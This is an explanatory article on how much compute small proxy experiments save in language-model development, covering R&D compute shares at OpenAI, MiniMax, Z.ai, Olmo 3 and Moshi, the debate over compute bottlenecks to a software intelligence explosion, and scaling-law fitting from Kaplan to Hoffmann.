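# Small-scale experiments and extrapolation in AI capabilities research: how much compute they save

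## Where experiment compute goes and why it matters for safety

Small-scale experiments in AI research test an idea on a small model to help decide how to train a large one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run them constantly because a full-size training run can cost many millions of dollars and plenty of ideas don't work. It is less clear how much computing power, or compute, these experiments save. The answer matters for understanding what limits the pace of AI progress, and for a common argument in AI safety about what will happen once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

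### From experiments to a final run

A language model is a program that predicts text. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The loss measures this error, so a lower loss is better. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

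Before training a model, developers have to choose its hyperparameters (for example the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters shift at each step), the design of the network and the mixture of text. Theory gives only partial guidance, so they try alternatives. In a hyperparameter search, they train the same model many times under different settings. In an ablation, they remove or change one component and measure how much worse or better the model becomes. Where they can, they run these experiments on a proxy model, a small stand-in for the large target model they want to learn about. They then choose one recipe for the final training run, which produces the model they release. Experiment compute is all research and development compute except what the final training run uses.

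The Olmo 3 models, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released with unusually full documentation, are an example of this. The developers first pretrained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on a very large body of text, then on a smaller, curated selection. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the result, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). That covers one pass through the pipeline. The developers had to find settings for each stage, and for reinforcement learning, where there is little theory, they had to run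 several experiments to find good hyperparameters for each base model.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the GPU time used by the whole Olmo 3 project. Final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total, and included hyperparameter searches, ablations, trials of data mixtures and failed runs. Development's share was about half for an earlier generation of the same institute's models, which had a simpler pipeline.

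### The final run's share of the bill

Commercial developers publish nothing so detailed, but their accounts allow a rough estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in the period, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million.

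The numerator and denominator of each share come from different evidence. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the denominator, total research compute, comes from the listing documents and covers the twelve months ending in September 2025 for MiniMax and in June 2025 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each period with the models the company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because a firm pays for a model's development some time before releasing it.

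The upper half, the cost of the final runs, nobody disclosed. Denain and Wu took an estimate of each released model's training FLOP and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one GPU × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves. The article assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ FLOP on the article's assumed chip, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run uses about 11 million GPU-hours and costs about $22 million. The least favourable values in both ranges raise the cost to $56 million, and the most favourable lower it to $12 million. Even if the FLOP count is exact, these two assumptions can change the estimate more than fourfold. The uncertainty is greater for reinforcement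 learning, where the article gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

Denain and Wu call the error bars on all three shares wide. For example, their 90% interval for the final training cost of one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, runs from $5 million to $51 million, and the median of $18 million is about 40% of the company's final-run spending for 2025. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is an underestimate because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the denominator. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed figure covers fees to outside compute providers but omits the hardware the company owns.

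The OpenAI estimate rests on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share about 12%. The largest item in the cost of final runs is GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. Its cost ranges from $130 million, using the lowest value for every input, including price, to $1.2 billion, using the highest. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of $5 billion. The exact figure of 9.6% is therefore unreliable, but final runs took a minority of the money under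 any reasonable choice of inputs.

These shares are of dollars, not FLOP. A final run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while experiments involve waiting, debugging and crashed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, an invented but plausible ratio, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the dollars. Counting in FLOP would therefore narrow the gap between experiments and final runs, not widen it as Morrison and colleagues write, because an idle GPU costs money but performs no operations. Dollars or GPU-hours may still be the better unit for studying what limits research, since a chip waiting on a stalled experiment is not available for another one.

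These figures all describe 2024 and 2025, and budgets have grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving users, and its commitments for 2026 total roughly $50 billion, about three times the 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

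### What the rest of the money buys

According to Denain and Wu, the remaining 77% to 90% of the companies' spending goes to experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that existing models write for training new ones), basic research, and the training of models that the companies never release. The split among these is not public. One reason the total is so large, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is that researchers need a lot of compute to find out whether an algorithm still works at scale.

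In the open Olmo 3 project, development took 68.5% of the compute of pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and over 91% of the compute of every later stage. It reached 97.5% for choosing data mixtures and training on curated text. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise since the previous generation to the number of stages, because each added stage needs its own trial and error. Their percentages exclude 4.9 million GPU-hours used for synthetic data on a different type of chip. The company estimates include such work, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.

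Experiments took an even larger share of compute for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model for spoken conversation from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs. The final runs used less than 4% of the project's compute. Design work and hyperparameter tuning used 71%, ablations and safety analyses 11%, failed runs about 10% and debugging just under 4%. Only 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and nineteen runs, each longer than three GPU-years, used 30%. There were only eighty ablations, but thirteen of them took more than a GPU-year each, mostly because the team repeated compute-intensive pretraining with one component changed.

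For the plain text model inside Moshi, the final run's share of compute was 15.5%, close to the figure for Olmo 3. López-Rauhut and colleagues' explanation is that researchers on text models have scaling laws, fitted formulas that give the loss as a function of model size, data or compute, which let them learn a good deal from small proxies. Speech-to-speech models had no such formulas, so Kyutai had to do more of its exploring at full scale. This is plausible, but a single project cannot establish it. Kyutai was also a new organisation with no earlier models to build on, and its logs included exploratory work that other developers may not count.

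### Why small runs are attractive

The attraction of a proxy model is its price. Training passes every token through the model, so a model of *p* parameters that trains on *d* tokens needs about

*c* = 6*pd*

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data. Developers who enlarge a model usually enlarge its training data too, because a large model trained on too little text doesn't use its full capacity. If the two grow at the same rate, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

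According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one run at about 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. These models are 8, 32 and 256 times smaller than the large one, and the number of runs is the square of that factor.

They applied this rate when comparing two network designs, for which they trained 1,535 models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. At that rate, the whole set used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. Most of the compute in such a study goes to the largest size. Here, the 256 runs at 134 million parameters used as much as 4 billion-parameter runs, and the other 1,279 runs together used less than two thirds of one.

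Measured GPU time follows the rule fairly well. *LinMix* (2026), which uses many small proxy models to choose the mixture of training data for larger models, lists the GPU time for each model size. The table shows how many smaller runs use the same GPU time as one run of a billion-parameter model, as predicted by the formula and as measured.

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run | Runs for the price of one 1-billion run, by formula | The same, by measured hours |
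|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 1,067 | 1,165 |
| 60 million | 2 billion | 0.7 | 267 | 333 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | 100 | 137 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A swarm of 1,024 proxies at 100 million parameters used about 1,800 GPU-hours, roughly as much as one target run at 4 billion. The saving depends on the target's size, and for a target of only 1 billion parameters the same swarm would use nearly eight times as much compute as the target run. Ten runs at 4 billion parameters, done to check the answers, used about 17,000 of the 34,000 GPU-hours behind the reported experiments, while all the proxy swarms together used under 7,000. A company that already trusted the method would need fewer checks, but still some.

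The exchange rate also doesn't measure whether a researcher learns as much from 65,536 tiny runs as from the one large run they replace. Small models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters, for example, so each question takes more runs.

### The argument from cheap labour

One argument in AI safety holds that automating research would speed up safety research, which makes models reliable and controllable, more than capabilities research, which makes them more powerful. AI systems already do a growing share of research work, and companies may soon run very large numbers of them as automated researchers. That would make research labour abundant without adding chips, which are already the larger expense. By Epoch AI's figures for 2025, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. Capabilities research would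 then run short of compute, because companies would have far more ideas than they could test at scale. The argument assumes that safety research needs much less compute, so extra labour would turn more directly into results. It also assumes that large experiments have no substitute that uses much less compute. If thousands of tiny models can answer a question that now takes a billion-parameter run, capabilities researchers can also turn abundant labour into progress on a modest compute budget. The gap between the two fields then narrows, even if safety research needs as little compute as the argument supposes, which its critics doubt.

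## Three views of how much large-scale experimentation is needed

The question of whether methods that use less compute can replace large experiments comes up most often in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. Sceptics argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop it. Both sides accept that AI research needs experiments and that small ones are useful. They disagree about how large an experiment has to be before a company can act on its result.

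### Small experiments can find most improvements

Tom Davidson makes the case for small experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He starts with the sceptics' position that researchers can learn which ideas work only by running experiments, and experiments take compute. On this view, better planning gets more out of a fixed stock of chips up to a point, after which adding researchers helps little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments.

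Davidson replies that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments, and the number of experiments can grow while the number of chips stays the same. If training a model to a certain level of ability takes 10²³ FLOP, an algorithm that is twice as efficient reduces this to 5 × 10²² FLOP, so a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

A sceptic can object that the experiments that matter still need as much compute as before. These may be near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson's example is an experiment that takes 1% of a company's compute. The company can run only a hundred of these at a time, because better algorithms make the frontier model more capable for the same compute but don't reduce the compute that an experiment of this size uses.

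Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. First, researchers may not need them, because they may be able to extrapolate from runs that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. For example, if the largest run grows a hundredfold while the supply of chips grows tenfold, the world can run a tenth as many experiments at 1% of the largest run's size. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson says it did not.

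The historical argument is weaker than it looks. It counts experiments across the whole world, but a company that raised its research budget as fast as its spending on training runs could afford as many near-frontier experiments as before. The argument also needs a reliable measure of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With so much uncertainty, a substantial slowdown over the decade would be hard to detect. The article also argues that some of the measured progress may come from a few older improvements that save more compute as training runs grow, so the measured rate could have stayed high even if researchers were finding fewer new improvements.

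Davidson concedes part of this in another text, accepting that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model and that rising compute has not increased their number. He also lowers his estimate of the returns to software research because researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if hardware stayed fixed.

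Davidson also argues that a company with far more labour than it has now could run experiments at smaller scales, design them better, stop them early, come up with better ideas for algorithms and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he distrusts forecasts for AI research based on how easily labour replaces capital in manufacturing. He accepts that an influx of automated researchers might achieve little at first. Research would speed up once companies had reorganised it around plentiful labour, which he thinks fast-thinking systems might do in days or weeks.

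He also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments. It might extrapolate from small runs, design much better experiments, improve scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and break up tasks), or train each model on data that earlier models generated. Compute would be a hard limit only if it blocked all of these routes. This supports his case about the overall pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute small experiments save, because a company could improve its scaffolding quickly and still need enormous runs to test a new network design.

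Companies could also aim for a smaller final model. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one participant suggested that automated researchers could plan for a final run of about 10²⁵ FLOP and develop algorithms for that size, where they could run many experiments near full scale. They would give up about a factor of a thousand in training compute, which the participant equated to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Another participant agreed that this would make sense if progress at the smaller scale were, for example, a hundred times faster. Nobody has measured how much faster research would go at that scale.

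Davidson expects compute to become a limit at some point, most likely after several orders of magnitude of progress, though he describes the post as a rough research note. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, the number of training operations adjusted for better algorithms, will rise by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year without more hardware.

### Some findings appear only at large scale

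Several people who have worked on large models describe ideas that look good on a small model and fail on a large one, or the reverse. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced their company's staff, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress. One said experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not speed up progress enormously.

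One researcher warned that many small experiments would have limited value if their results did not carry over to larger scales. Their first example was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images or other data and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The researcher said such techniques may be ineffective at small scale but work with more compute. The other example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. RLHF works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, OpenAI's much smaller models from 2018 and 2019.

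This could happen because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior the model already shows some of the time. If a model succeeds at a task once in ten attempts on average, 64 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success to learn from. If a weaker model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of even one success in 64 is about 6%. An experiment on the weaker model would then provide very little evidence about the training method, even if the method was good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives this as one reason to expect reinforcement learning to work poorly below a certain scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

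In the comments on *Slow corporations*, one participant uses the same reasoning to doubt that researchers could have developed RLHF, tool use or reasoning models by running many experiments on models the size of GPT-2. Epoch AI agrees that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on models that small. It adds that the ideas could have arisen at small scale, and sometimes did, but that researchers needed larger models to find out whether they worked. The example shows that a model can be too small to be informative, but not how large it has to be. The other participant finds it implausible that results would fail to carry over from runs that are well below the frontier but still large in absolute terms.

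Changes to pretraining can also fail at scale, even though their effect on the loss is easier to measure. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, described research as a cycle of having an idea, testing it at several scales and working out what went wrong. Teams fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, but they never know whether the trend will hold, and a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

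An invented example shows how such a reversal can arise. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. Suppose a change to the network has the gain

*g* = (*C* ÷ 10²⁰)^0.1

where *C* is the compute of the training run. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain is 0.63, which means the change makes training less efficient, and a researcher who tests only at that size will drop it. At 10²⁰ FLOP it makes no difference. At 10²⁶ FLOP the gain is about 4, so the company could reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute. An improvement like this, whose gain changes with the size of the run, is scale-dependent.

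If many improvements are scale-dependent, large experiments make good ideas easier to notice. A new method has to beat a carefully tuned standard one, and a small advantage can be hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. Forethought's *Notes* argues that the advantage of scale-dependent improvements becomes more obvious with more compute, so finding them takes less skill.

Douglas has a further reason for thinking that companies have to keep making large runs throughout the research. A team that experiments only on small runs may adopt a series of changes that each look efficient and end up with a recipe that no longer scales, and only a large run would reveal this. But in the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that the best researchers stand out by how quickly they try experiments at smaller scales. He also guessed that with ten times the compute, the Gemini programme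 would move perhaps five times as fast. This suggests that compute was an important limit, but it doesn't show what size of experiment he would have run with more of it.

### What company spending shows

Companies' spending is another argument that large experiments are needed. A developer wants to spend as little as possible on each useful result, so it would not pay for large experiments if small ones gave the same information. Yet experiments and other development work take most of the research compute at the companies for which estimates exist. Kyutai's logs for its speech model Moshi show that a small minority of long runs can account for most of a project's compute.

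This is good evidence that large experiments are worth their price today, but a company might pay for them for reasons other than finding improvements, such as insurance. Suppose a final run costs $100 million and the new recipe has a 10% chance of a flaw that appears only at scale and would waste the run. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $5 million test is worth buying if it catches the flaw more than half the time, even if small experiments found every improvement in the recipe.

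How companies use compute also depends on the price of labour. According to Forethought's interviews, small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. A company that is short of researchers may sensibly run one large experiment even when fifty small ones would use less compute, because somebody would have to design, code and interpret all fifty. With abundant automated labour, this would matter much less, so companies might choose differently. Existing budgets are therefore not enough to determine what they would do in the situation the safety argument is about.

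The interviewers also asked directly how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI researchers ran experiments at smaller scales wherever possible and extrapolated the results. The table shows the answers beside two other savings and each researcher's estimate of the overall speed-up.

| Researcher | Smaller experiments where possible | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Overall pace of progress |
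|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 30% faster | 15% faster | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | More than from fixing all bugs | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Less than from fixing all bugs | 5 years' progress in 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 4 times as fast | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | "Massively speeds things up" | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 |
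| 5 | 15% to 20% faster | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 |

Three of the five interviewees expected smaller experiments to save a lot of compute, so the interviews only partly support the case for large experiments. The low estimates are also ambiguous. Companies already routinely test ideas on small models, and someone who thinks they do so nearly as often as they can would expect little further saving. That person could still believe that small experiments save a lot of compute compared with running none.

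The numbers are rough. Researcher 5's estimates for individual savings, including one for better allocation of resources, multiply to only about 1.5 even at the top of each range, yet the researcher expected overall progress to be five to ten times as fast. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at its present scale.

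People who stress large experiments can still make forecasts close to Davidson's. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article on software progress, expects strong compute bottlenecks, but he gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year if AI systems automate research. Davidson gives 10% to 40% for much the same event.

### What counts as small grows with the frontier

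Henry Josephson, then a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, takes a position between these in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. From a review of past improvements and a few small tests, he concludes that the most valuable improvements give their full benefit only with a lot of compute. He is closer to the sceptics, but he does not think researchers need constant runs at the frontier to find such improvements.

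Josephson agrees with Davidson that extrapolation is possible, but suspects that Davidson overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed at leading companies. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small next to GPT-4's training run, but far larger than what companies could run a few years earlier or what independent researchers can afford now. He thinks that these mid-scale experiments, together with theory and good judgement about what to try, are probably enough to identify improvements that help at scale. Companies with more compute would keep an advantage because they could search at sizes where such improvements become visible.

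At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, as in the earlier cost example, a hundred H100s use about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP in a week and cost about $34,000. The final run of GPT-4o, by Epoch AI's estimate, used between 660 and 3,300 times as much compute. Compute grows with the square of model size when training data grows in proportion, so the week-long run could train a model roughly 25 to 60 times smaller than GPT-4o. Josephson gives no duration for his mid-scale runs, but five hundred chips for a month would use about twenty times as much compute as the week-long run and cost about $720,000.

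The number of informative experiments a company can afford is

*N* = *E* ÷ (*f* × *F*)

where *E* is its experiment compute, *F* is the compute of the final run and *f* is the smallest fraction of the final run that still gives a trustworthy answer. Suppose that *E* is nine times *F*, as in a company that spends a tenth of its research compute on the final run. If an experiment has to be a tenth the size of the final run, the company can afford 90. If a thousandth is enough, it can afford 9,000.

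In Davidson's account, *f* can keep falling because researchers get better at extrapolating. If a company has to test its ideas close to full scale, *f* stays high and *N* is small. In Josephson's account, *f* is low, but the smallest useful experiment grows with the final run. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run thousands of useful experiments, but more efficient algorithms would not by themselves increase that number. Josephson and Davidson therefore disagree partly about whether the minimum useful size is an absolute amount of compute or a share of the frontier run.

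Josephson presents this idea as a suspicion and offers no data on it. His own experiments could not test it because they all used models of about 165 million parameters. The idea is still plausible, since it would explain how companies keep finding improvements without running everything at full size and why they keep asking for more chips.

Forethought's *Notes* describes a mechanism that would raise the minimum size, in which new groups of improvements become available as training runs reach certain sizes, and researchers then use up the easy ones. With compute fixed, no new groups would become available, and progress would probably slow. But the same mechanism makes past rates of progress a poor guide to the future. If a software intelligence explosion began after a large build-up of compute, researchers might find many improvements that were not available at the sizes of today's models.

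### Where the views part

Four questions separate these positions.

Davidson's argument depends heavily on researchers being able to predict a large run's loss from small runs, because reliable extrapolation would let a company skip many of its large experiments. Douglas objects that the trend may break beyond the largest model tested. Even with a good forecast of loss, researchers would not know how well the model responds to later training such as RLHF.

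The best settings for a small model may not suit a large one. If the right learning rate changes unpredictably with size, a company has to repeat its hyperparameter search on models near full scale. Researchers could also mistake a good idea for a bad one, because when a method that worked on a small model fails on a large one, the cause may be either the method itself or settings that no longer fit.

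Choosing between ideas may take less information than predicting a loss. A company deciding between two network designs needs to know which will be better at the target size, and a small test can get this right even if it forecasts the loss poorly. But the ranking may change with scale. In a comment on the copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that small experiments can still be useful when gains differ between small and large models, as long as the gains change predictably. In the invented example above, the new design would perform worse in runs at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, but by less each time, and extending that trend would give the crossing point at 10²⁰. The reader accepted that modern improvements may be much less predictable than this.

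Companies may use the compute they save to run more experiments instead of reducing the total they use for capabilities research. Josephson cites an observation by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that companies usually respond to cheaper training by spending more, because a more intelligent model is so valuable. The same may be true of experiments, especially where researchers already have more ideas than they have the chips to test. Research budgets would then not shrink, but each chip would produce more results, and the company would have more work for automated researchers.

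## Predicting a large run's loss from small runs

Whether a scaling law lets a company skip large experiments depends on how small the models used to fit it can be and how far beyond their size it still holds.

### The formula

Most researchers use the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs:

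*L* = *L*₀ + *A* ÷ *p*^α + *B* ÷ *d*^β

*L* is the loss at the end of training, and *p* and *d* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from their runs. *L*₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. Together they make up the reducible loss.

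Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants again from 240 of the same runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They got *L*₀ = 1.817, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2.53 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and the irreducible loss to about 16%.

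Since training compute *c* is about 6*pd*, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of text. To find the best split, replace *d* in the formula with *c* ÷ 6*p* and look for the value of *p* at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α*A* ÷ *p*^α = β*B* ÷ *d*^β

This condition determines how fast the model and the text should grow as the budget grows:

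*p* ∝ *c*^(β ÷ (α + β)) and *d* ∝ *c*^(α ÷ (α + β))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting both back into the formula leaves the reducible loss as a power of compute alone:

*L* − *L*₀ ∝ *c*^(−αβ ÷ (α + β))

If both exponents are 0.3, which is close to the published estimates, the reducible loss falls as *c*^−0.15. With ten times the compute, the developer should make both the model and the text about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). This cuts the reducible loss by about 29% (10^−0.15 ≈ 0.71). Halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

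Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a forecast has to be precise to be useful. With the same exponents, if a forecast puts the reducible loss 1% too low, reaching the predicted loss would take 7% more compute. An error of 5% corresponds to about 40% more compute, which is as large as many of the improvements that researchers hope to detect.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but developers now often train small models on far more text because small models take less compute to run. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the formula predicts that a model of 500 million parameters needs about 48 billion tokens to match the loss of the billion-parameter model in the example above. That takes 20% more compute in training, but the finished model is half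 the size.

### From small runs to a forecast

Lourie and colleagues followed the whole procedure with very small models. They chose seven sizes, each about twice as large as the one before, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They used the four smallest, up to 34 million, to fit the law, and the next two, 67 and 134 million, to make decisions about the method. They kept the largest for a final test.

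Next they tuned the training settings for each model size, because the formula describes the best loss a model can reach with a given size and amount of text, and a badly tuned run would measure that loss wrongly. At each size they drew random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), and tried more than 800 at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. To get results for eight lengths of training from each run, they saved the model at eight points and continued from each for another 25% of the steps taken so far, lowering the learning rate almost to zero as developers do at the end of a real run.

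A team also needs to know when it has tuned enough. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, so the losses from a random search should follow a predictable distribution. If they don't, the search has probably missed the best settings.

A program then fits the formula's five constants to the best loss measured for each model size and length of training. Errors in this step can go unnoticed. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues' program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the same paper's other two methods implied about 20. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text.

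Finally, the researchers compare the law's prediction with the loss of a model they left out of the fit. If the two agree, they use the law to predict the loss at the target size. The check only tests extrapolation up to the size of the held-out model, and the target is usually much larger.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known case of small runs giving the wrong answer concerns how to split compute between parameters and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed that the loss of language models falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and concluded that model size should grow as *c*^0.73 and training text as *c*^0.27, where *c* is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. The gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute,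 the model would be 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, compared with 32 times for both under Hoffmann's.

Developers had built several very large models roughly following Kaplan's rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The refitted formula gives losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Dividing compute poorly between parameters and tokens therefore raises the loss only slightly, although at this scale it takes a lot of compute to lower the loss by that much.

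Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's result to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, designed for 131 billion tokens, for all runs. They took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, when the learning rate was still too high for a good result. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result, then changing the method one step at a time, using more than 900 runs on two collections of text. They started from an exponent of 0.88, the value Kaplan's team had found before they corrected for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

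| Method, each row adding to the one before | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

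The largest change came from counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. Kaplan's team had left it out, which understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup, a period at the start when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Many small models would have done best with about that much text or less, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and that need seemed to grow slowly with model size. Hoffmann's explanation, the learning rate schedule, accounted for very little.

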